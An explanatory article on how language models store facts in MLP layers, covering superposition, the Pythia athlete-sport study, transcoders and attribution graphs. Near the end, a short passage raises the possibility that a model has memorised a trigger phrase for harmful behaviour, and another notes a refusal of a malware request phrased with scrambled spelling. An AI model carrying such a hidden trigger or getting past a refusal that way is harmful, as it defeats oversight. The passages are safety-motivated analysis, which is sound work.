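Elhage and colleagues trained their tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. What it learned depended on how often the features were present. When they were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in the pentagon.

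The geometry of the pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and directions that are not neighbours have one of −0.81. If only the first feature is present, the dot products with the five directions, going around the pentagon, are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU removes everything except the first feature. If the first and third features are both present, the values become

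0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5

and the same operation leaves only the second feature, which is absent. When each feature is independently absent 90 percent of the time, two or more are present on only about 8 percent of inputs. If each were present half the time, the figure would be 81 percent.

Larger networks have much more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can compute with features in superposition, for example by taking their absolute values. They suggest that a real network may behave like a noisy version of a much larger one, in which every feature would have its own neuron. But they say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

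### A neuron that computes "Michael AND Jordan"

Superposition alone would be a manageable problem. In a linear layer, we could find the direction of each feature, work out what the layer does with it, and add up the results. The nonlinearity rules this out, as an example from researchers at Google DeepMind shows. Consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(a + b − 1)

where a is 1 if the first name is Michael and b is 1 if the surname is Jordan. Otherwise they are 0.

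| Name | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 1. If we start from "Keith Smith", the whole increase comes with "Jordan" when we change the first name first, and with "Michael" when we change the surname first. Neither feature therefore accounts for a fixed share of the output.

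This neuron is still easy to read, because it has only one job. Suppose that it must also respond to Tim Duncan, another basketball player. With t for "Tim" and u for "Duncan", it could compute

ReLU(a + b + t + u − 1)

but it would then respond equally to "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". Different weights can't solve the problem. If the neuron's threshold is θ, the weights for "Michael" and "Jordan" must add up to more than θ, and so must those for "Tim" and "Duncan". All four then add up to more than 2θ, so at least one of the two swapped names must also exceed the threshold.

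The layer can still give the right answers if other neurons cancel the unwanted responses. But then no single neuron shows what the layer does with "Michael Duncan", and we have to add up the contributions of many neurons.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

The example comes from *Fact Finding*, in which Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to read how the language model Pythia-2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. They expected facts about people to involve a lot of superposition, for two reasons. Many people share a first name or surname, so the model often can't attach a fact to a single token. Facts about different people also rarely interfere, because the model doesn't have to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token.

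Each prompt gave an example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The Google DeepMind researchers used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. This threshold makes lucky guesses less likely, but some correct answers may still have been guesses.

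They then removed as much of the model as they could. One attention head in layer 16 played a large role in extracting the sport from the vector at the end of the name. They combined its weights with the unembedding vectors of the three sports to make a linear classifier, which replaced the rest of the model. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. Next they removed all the text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages. Accuracy was still as high as 94 percent with enough MLP layers, and 85 percent if they stopped after layer 6.

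For two-token names, they could also simplify the first two layers. Attention there essentially adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname, and the MLP in layer 1 can be left out. The reduced model added the two vectors and passed the sum through five MLP layers (2 to 6) and a linear classifier. It still gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three equally common sports.

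The reduction supports the view that early attention brings the parts of a name together and that MLP layers then add the facts, at least for these athletes in this model. It also narrowed the problem to explaining how about 50,000 neurons turn the sum of two name vectors into a sport.

### Do the neurons recognise the name in one step?

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised form of recall that a single MLP layer could carry out alone. The layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a Michael Jordan feature, and the weights leading out of this feature contain the facts about him. The paper acknowledges that superposition may seem to undermine this mechanism.

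The Google DeepMind researchers tested a single-step hypothesis that allows for superposition, in which each neuron performs an AND for many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also promote some wrong facts, but each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, so the errors would mostly average out while the right facts added up. All the neurons would read the name directly, so the five layers could work in parallel.

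If that were true, the layers would not depend on one another's outputs. The researchers tested this by replacing what one MLP layer passed to another with an average. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but layer 2 might only transform every name in the same fixed way, in which case later layers would depend on its output even if it did none of the recognition.

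The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete, since recognising the name is the same task each time. The researchers collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one moderate correlation was between his NBA draft year and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covers only one person, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same neurons recognise him and supply all his facts at once.

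A third test asked where the AND takes place. For any quantity f in the model, the researchers defined the nonlinear excess for "Michael Jordan" as

excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) − f(other first name, Jordan) + f(neither name)

with averages over about 100 first names and 100 surnames. For the AND neuron above, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For a neuron that simply adds 1 for each name, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Measuring the excess before and after a neuron's nonlinearity shows whether the neuron computes the AND itself or receives the result from an earlier layer.

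The researchers added up the excess that neurons created themselves and passed directly to the attention head that reads the sport. The median was only about 23 percent of the total, so much of the recognition seems to happen in earlier neurons, whose results other neurons then process further. The researchers warn that the measure involved many subjective choices and don't want to rely on it too heavily, but all three tests are evidence against recognition happening in a single step.

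### Does the model scramble the name first?

Their second hypothesis is that the first few layers "hash" the name and later layers look up the hashed vector. Hashing turns the name into a vector almost perpendicular to the vector of every other name, including names that share a token with it.

Hashing would solve the problem with "Michael Duncan". If a name is represented as the sum of two parts, a neuron that responds to both basketball players must also respond to at least one of the swapped names. If "Michael Duncan" has its own direction, the neuron need not respond to it. Even an MLP with random weights should be fairly good at hashing, so the stored facts would all be in the lookup stage.

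The sport became readable fairly gradually, which contradicts the strict form of the hypothesis. That form implies that the sport should be unreadable during hashing and then appear suddenly. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a linear probe after each layer on 80 percent of the names and tested it on the rest. It was right for about 50 percent of athletes before the first of the five MLP layers, so some names already contain a clue. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, and at no stage did the vectors contain only a scrambled name.

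The MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1. Pure hashing shouldn't produce this difference, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned about the names.

In a further experiment, the researchers did find signs of hashing. If a layer were linear, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would have the same average as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The researchers measured the distance between these two averages and divided it by the distance they got when they replaced the swapped names with unrelated unknown names. The result is 0 if the two averages are identical and about 1 if they are as far apart as they would be with unrelated names. Most of the MLP layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. After the researchers shuffled the weights, the layers scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made them better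 at separating names that share parts.

They also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it activates more strongly for the baseball player about 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, lowering the typical probability of the right answer from about 85 to 75 percent. The neuron partly strengthens a baseball signal that is already there, but it still picked out baseball players fairly well when the researchers removed the directions most closely related to that signal.

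Even this neuron doesn't have a single meaning. In news articles, it activated mostly in passages about baseball and sometimes about other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia text, it also activated on "External" in "External links". Someone who saw only the athletes would probably call it a baseball neuron, and that label would describe much of what it does in this task.

The strict version of hashing is therefore false, but a looser version could be right, in which early layers mostly separate the names while adding some information about the sport. The researchers found this version very hard to test. In one experiment, they removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, and the baseball neuron could still tell the sports apart slightly better than chance. The neuron might have been responding to information specific to each athlete.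 But the vectors are noisy, so the removal may also have left some of what baseball players have in common.

After about six to seven person-months of work, Nanda and colleagues judged that they had fallen short of their main goal of explaining the computation. They also see a weakness in having studied only 1,500 facts when each of the five MLP layers has about 10,000 neurons. So few facts could fit many explanations, and the neurons must also serve many facts and functions that the study didn't examine.

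### Why there may be no intermediate steps to find

To study memorisation without the complications of a language model, Nanda and colleagues also trained MLPs with one or two layers to give random binary labels to pairs of integers. They knew every fact these networks had to learn and could generate as much data as they liked, but the networks were no easier to interpret. The published posts contain no measurements from these experiments, which the researchers later said they left out because all the results were negative.

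*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a similar outcome in a simple model that learned a table of random bits perfectly, with a solution spread over all its neurons. The model stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the best solution the author could construct stored only 1.58, so the author could not explain exactly how the trained model worked.

The Google DeepMind researchers argue that such failures may come from the task itself. They distinguish macrofeatures, which many examples share, from microfeatures, which are specific to one example or a few closely related ones. "The first name is George" is a macrofeature, and "this is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. An image classifier can use macrofeatures such as edges, because edges help it recognise images it has never seen. In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones, apart from showing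 how common each answer is. So no macrofeature available before the lookup can help find the answer.

The intermediate activations may still contain macrofeatures such as the first name, but these don't explain how the network finds the sport. The rest must be combinations of microfeatures. For any finite set of athletes, we can describe a neuron exactly by listing its output for each one, for example

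3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

The description is correct, but it is just a table. The network's output is a sum of such tables, and training adjusts them until the sum is right for every athlete.

Here is an invented example in which three neurons contribute to a score. A positive total means baseball and a negative one means basketball.

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
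|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan (basketball) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Tim Duncan (basketball) | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Babe Ruth (baseball) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| George Brett (baseball) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The totals are correct for all four athletes, although neurons 1 and 2 each have the right sign for only two of them. Neuron 1 favours baseball for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth, and we could look for something the two share, but the totals are correct whether or not they share anything. On this view, the smooth rise in probe accuracy is unsurprising, because the activations after each layer contain part of a sum that is correct only at the end.

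### Does compressed storage have to be unreadable?

The argument is convincing for pure memorisation, partly because the conclusion almost follows from the definition. If no shared property helps to predict the answers, the network can't compute a helpful one as an intermediate step. It is less clear how much of a language model's factual recall is pure memorisation.

Many tasks mix memorisation with what the Google DeepMind researchers call rules of thumb. Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a model has to memorise "children". Facts about the same thing can also be correlated, so a network can use less capacity by storing them together. In both cases, shared features could appear in the intermediate activations, and only the exceptions require pure lookup.

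The researchers chose sports because they seemed close to pure memorisation, but even there the parts of a name gave some information about the sport. Other facts have more structure. For example, someone born in Japan probably speaks Japanese, so a model could use nationality as an intermediate step and store only the exceptions separately. Lookups of facts that are easier to predict from one another may therefore be easier to read than the sports lookup.

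The argument also allows for readable microfeatures, and the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B seem to be examples. A neuron for Barack Obama is an understandable step between his name and the facts about him, even though it doesn't help the model look up facts about anyone else. Nanda and colleagues thought it fairly likely that Pythia has a feature for each entity, but when they tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, they found no sign of individual neurons that supply all nine.

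Random data doesn't always produce an unreadable network either. When Ravfogel and colleagues used random facts, the answers were still readable as separate parts of the trained subject embeddings. This disproves the claim that memorised facts can't leave readable structure, but not the narrower claim about intermediate steps. Each subject had its own row in the embedding table, and finding a row involves no steps to interpret. A name of several tokens can't be looked up this way because it has no row of its own.

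A neuron that groups facts with the same answer, like the baseball neuron, could also be readable. Suppose that hashing gives each athlete a random direction in the 2,560 dimensions of Pythia's residual stream, and that a neuron's input vector is the sum of the directions of 500 baseball players. The dot product is about 1 for these players and about 0 for everyone else, with typical noise of √(500/2,560) ≈ 0.44. The neuron would respond more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random other athlete about 95 percent of the time. With 10,000 players, the noise would be about 2, and this would fall to about 64 percent. So readable neurons of this kind can work for small groups, but a model that knows many more players would have to combine many neurons.

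How hard an MLP is to read also depends on whether we want to understand the whole layer or each neuron. Garcia and colleagues construct an MLP from a formula, which lets us understand how the whole layer works without finding a meaning for any of its neurons. If trained MLPs follow a comparable rule, researchers might discover it, though not by inspecting neurons one at a time.

Efficient storage therefore rules out one neuron per fact, as the capacity results show, but it doesn't rule out every readable arrangement. The evidence better supports the conclusion that training doesn't particularly favor a readable one. Nanda and colleagues make this point. They see many dense ways to fit arbitrary facts and expect interpretable solutions only where a task has structure that training can exploit.

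### Treating the early layers as a table of names

Nanda and colleagues recommend studying what early MLP layers produce instead of trying to explain how they compute facts. They call the output a multi-token embedding. The embedding table has a vector for "Jordan" but none for "Michael Jordan", so the early layers produce one, and linear projections of this vector reveal his sport and other attributes. Interpretability researchers don't usually ask how the model computes an entry in the embedding table, and Nanda and colleagues suggest treating the early layers the same way.

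The comparison works best if the early layers depend only on the name. To test whether early layers generally depend only on nearby tokens, the researchers compared Pythia's vectors for tokens in their full context with its vectors for the same tokens when the context was cut to at most nine preceding tokens. The vectors were more similar in early layers than in later ones. But even at layer 0, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was often below 0.95, and it was especially low for punctuation and common words such as "and" and "of". Google DeepMind describes early layers as specialising somewhat, but not fully, in recent tokens. For athletes' names, though, removing the earlier text had little effect on how well the researchers could read the sport.

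If we take this approach without understanding how the layers work, we may not know whether we have found all the facts they add to a name. We can measure how much of the model's performance the known facts account for, but a fact that rarely matters in the test data would hardly affect that measurement.

This matters for AI safety because researchers hope to use interpretability to find dangerous capabilities or intentions. In a comment on Nanda and colleagues' first post, Lawrence Chan gives canary strings as an extreme case. These are unique strings that people put into documents to detect later whether a model trained on them. Some models can reproduce these strings, and there is probably no structure behind them to interpret. Chan hopes that no important reasoning depends heavily on such memorisation. If that is right, researchers could still recognise the circuits that use facts for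 something dangerous, even if they couldn't say how the model recalls those facts or list them all.

That hope seems reasonable for a capability that requires planning or several steps of reasoning. It seems less reasonable if a model has memorised a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour, because researchers would then need to find the memorised phrase itself. Chan expects that, without a conceptual breakthrough, the most ambitious forms of interpretability will be useful mainly where they don't require understanding factual recall.

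It may at least be possible to tell which weights hold memorised content. *Goodfire's understanding memorization via loss curvature* measures how sharply a model's loss changes when its weights are moved in different directions. Changing weights used for general computation affects many texts and so changes the average loss a lot, while changing weights that hold a memorised text affects very few and hardly changes it. The method uses this difference to suppress memorised content. But the directions with little effect also include other rarely used patterns, and separating memorised content from the rest doesn't show what it contains.

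About a year after the study, Nanda reviewed it and called the results "fairly negative". Nanda still considered its account of the overall circuit one of the most trustworthy accounts of factual recall, while admitting to being biased. But Nanda had seen little work that built on it. Nanda's main lesson was to move from fully reverse-engineering a model's neurons to alternatives such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider network meant to be easier to read.

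## Can a learned replacement make an MLP readable?

When the neurons of an MLP layer are hard to read, we can train a second network to describe the layer in other units. The standard tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

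z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in z, so most entries of z are zero on any given input. A larger λ makes z sparser and the reconstruction worse. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, as they do with neurons.

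These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they describe a vector, not the weights that produced it. Even if we trained one autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, the layer's neurons would still lie between them. The neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one input feature depends on which others are present, as with "Michael" and "Jordan". The connection between an input feature and an output feature therefore has no fixed strength, and in a real layer it runs through very many neurons.

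Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows a feature for Polish surnames activating some feature after the MLP. We still wouldn't know whether Polish surnames always activate that later feature, or whether English surnames would too. Averaging over many prompts would help with that but hide what happens on any particular prompt.

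### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It receives the MLP layer's input and has to reproduce the layer's output:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec, with z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

A transcoder is itself an MLP, with many more hidden units than the original layer but only a few active at a time. Each hidden unit is a feature, and its encoder and decoder vectors correspond to a neuron's input and output vectors. One feature could respond only to Michael Jordan, and another only to Tim Duncan. The transcoder still has a nonlinearity, but it applies to features that ideally have one meaning each.

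This makes connections between layers much simpler. Let zᵢ(x) be the activation of a feature in an earlier layer and dᵢ its decoder vector, and let eⱼ be the encoder vector of a feature in a later layer. The earlier feature adds zᵢ(x) dᵢ to the residual stream, and the later one takes the dot product of the residual stream with eⱼ. The earlier feature therefore contributes

zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

to the later feature's input, before its ReLU and leaving out normalisation. Once training is over, the dot product is the same for every prompt, and only the activation varies. If the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and nothing when it is inactive. When attention carries the information to another token, the formula also includes the head's fixed matrix and the attention weight on that prompt.

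Researchers can use the fixed part to answer the question about surnames. In GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a layer 6 feature whose two strongest connections from layer 0 were with a feature for Eastern European surname endings, such as "kowski" and "chenko", and a feature for English surnames, such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". A single prompt might activate only one of the two, but the weights show both. They also identified the layer 0 features from weights, by comparing each encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

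They also tested whether they could work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. For one feature in layer 8, they traced contributions from a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket, and correctly guessed that it activates on semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern for 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. At the same sparsity, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as autoencoders in three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This comparison slightly favours transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on them and used the same rate for both.

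### From one layer to a whole model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to all of a model's MLP layers at once. Their cross-layer transcoder lets a feature that reads from one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With xˡ for the residual stream at layer l and aˡ for the activations of that layer's features,

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

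ŷˡ = W_dec^(1→l) a¹ + W_dec^(2→l) a² + … + W_dec^(l→l) aˡ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The vector ŷˡ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The cross-layer transcoder has extra connections because neighbouring layers often strengthen the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

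Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Replacing every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model, but small errors build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, they therefore add back the difference between the MLP's original output and the estimate at every layer and token, and fix the attention weights at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's.

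An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Each edge is an activation multiplied by a connection strength, as in the formula for two features, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

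### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents evidence that the model both works in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and uses a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that the researchers label "say a capital", which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the answer. The labels are approximate. For example, one Texas feature activates on text about law and government in the state, although law is irrelevant to this question.

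The graph describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original model. They chose the groups of features first, then suppressed each group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model no longer answered with a capital.

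They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that led through California to Sacramento. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

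Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes a similar test on the open model Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing the Texas step changed the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature changed it to "Sacramento". Suppressing the "capital" step instead made the model answer "Texas". *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the Dallas and Oakland graphs feature by feature. Features that kept their role when the city changed were in early layers, at layer 6.3 on average, while features that promote a particular answer were at layer 16.4.

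### Where the explanation stops

The graph splits the question into two lookups but doesn't explain either. The link between Texas and Austin appears as a set of edges whose strengths come from the trained weights. If a "say Austin" feature has an encoder vector that matches both "Texas" and "say a capital", that vector contains the fact, much as a single neuron could contain the link between "Obama", "spouse" and "Michelle". We can read the fact there, but we still don't know how the original neurons produce the same result.

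*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025) similarly argues that attribution graphs can trace the steps from Dallas to Austin but cannot directly show how models store factual knowledge in general.

The limit is easier to see in a one-step question. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 percent probability. In the graph, features for "plays" and "sport" promote several sports, while features for Michael Jordan promote basketball and lower the score for football. Ablations confirmed that the two routes are largely separate. This is consistent with the finding in Pythia-2.8B that an answer's score is a sum of partial contributions.

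But the simplified diagram shows recognition of the name as a single box. Ameisen and colleagues grouped into it features for "Michael", a layer 1 feature that already recognises "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features. One of the polysemantic features activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The box covers roughly the computation that the Google DeepMind researchers spent months trying to explain in Pythia.

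### What the replacement leaves out

The largest cross-layer transcoders still miss a substantial part of what the MLP layers compute:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average reconstruction error (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average number of active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Without corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas graph is one of those successes.

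The errors enter the graph as nodes with no inputs, so researchers can't trace what caused them. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

Another problem is feature splitting, in which a transcoder has many narrow features where we would expect one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A broad feature can also stop responding to cases that narrower features cover, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Smaller transcoders would probably split features less, but they would also capture less of the computation.

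Facts may need an especially large number of features. A transcoder feature that adds up evidence from the parts of a name is no better than a ReLU neuron at distinguishing Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan from Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same limit for sums. A feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, unless an earlier feature has combined the numbers. They found such intermediate features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

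There are only 100 ordered pairs of final digits, but a model may store facts about a very large number of people. Each person could require a separate feature, and training does little to make a transcoder learn the rare ones, because a mistake on a name that occurs once in ten million tokens hardly affects the average loss. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. A transcoder may therefore be least complete for obscure facts, which are the ones we most need it to list.

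Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph shows only that features for the token after "(B" promote this answer. It leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information influenced the attention pattern. The graphs also omit inactive features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default but suppressed by familiar names, so a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan doesn't show them unless a researcher adds them.

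### Does the replacement take the same steps?

A transcoder could reproduce every output of an MLP and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this with a small network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them.

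The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Four of its eight active features each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer kept the second step.

The training loss encourages such shortcuts, because an already active feature can write to further layers with little extra penalty. There are signs of the same effect in real models. In cross-layer graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders contributions accumulated steadily with depth. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma. Cross-layer transcoders also reportedly do badly on memorised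 sequences, for reasons not yet explained.

This bias makes the two-step route for Dallas more believable, since a cross-layer transcoder would tend to hide it. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin becomes less believable because part of it may come from the transcoder.

Even a transcoder for a single layer can miss structure that extends over many inputs, because training rewards it for preserving information but not geometry. For example, some evidence suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show features for particular combinations of numbers. If a model stores facts in separate parts of each subject's vector, as small trained transformers can, a transcoder might show a long list of features without revealing that arrangement.

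### Transcoders for open models

Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but other researchers can now do similar work on open models. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, computes attribution graphs and lets users change features and observe the effect. Its first version, released in 2025, supported Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B was added later. By August 2025, users of the website Neuronpedia had produced more than 7,000 graphs. Cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B came out that month.

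Transcoders for larger models followed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a set that covers Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that each layer's transcoder in that set has 163,840 features, and also used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for Gemma 3. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports support for transcoders from Meta and for a replacement model of Qwen3-1.7B by the group OpenMOSS. The OpenMOSS model has features for attention as well as for MLP layers, and its graphs show which pairs of features make one token attend to another, which addresses the gap in the Second World War example.

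Most of the open sets have a separate transcoder for each layer, partly because cross-layer transcoders need many more weights. A cross-layer feature in an early layer needs a decoder vector for every layer above it, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. In tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation, though not dramatically more.

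### Prediction as a standard

A transcoder can still be useful if it describes the MLP only approximately. Biologists work with models of molecules, cells and ecosystems that leave out most of the detail, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath expect the study of AI models to need a similar range of descriptions. We should therefore judge a transcoder by whether it correctly predicts the effects of changing the original model.

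Experiments on the original model often confirm what a learned replacement shows. Ameisen and colleagues built a graph from the replacement and compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Hanna and Ameisen tested prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Setting the features for the word after the article to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying those features' activations by five made it much more likely, while doing the same to random features didn't help. The features made almost no difference when the right article was "a", the more common one.

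Mao and colleagues ran a comparable test on models that extract facts from a conversation. In Qwen-3 4B, removing ten features from the circuit lowered the probability of the model's chosen token by about 70 percentage points more than removing ten random features. In the 0.6B model, removing circuit features made no detectable difference, even though the replacement model had the same top token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. A replacement model that matches the original's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the features in a graph matter.

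The replacement's predictions also become less accurate over successive layers. One layer after a change, the effects in the replacement and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably after that. Some of the agreement also comes from the method. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". That change is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, but little evidence of how many other facts the same layers contain.

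A transcoder is worth training only if it improves enough on the neurons. When GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, a few transcoder features account for most of one MLP layer's contribution, and matching them takes many more neurons. But the advantage disappears with 24 or more features, because one feature that raises the scores of all years equally makes the results worse. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders clearly better than neurons on interpretability and reconstruction measures, even after setting weak neuron activations to zero. But they note that attribution graphs built from ordinary neurons can also be informative, and later work found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

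## Are neurons a usable unit after all?

Dunefsky and colleagues argued for transcoders partly on the grounds that readable features are typically combinations of "extremely many neurons", so circuits made of neurons would be too large to study. More recent comparisons suggest that neurons are more usable than this, and that they looked worse before partly because many earlier comparisons measured them in the wrong place.

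### Measuring neurons before the output matrix

The numbers in an MLP layer's output vector don't correspond to individual neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, and a single active neuron can change nearly all of them. Earlier circuit studies often used these output numbers as their "neuron" baseline, so a calculation done by one neuron could seem to involve thousands of units.

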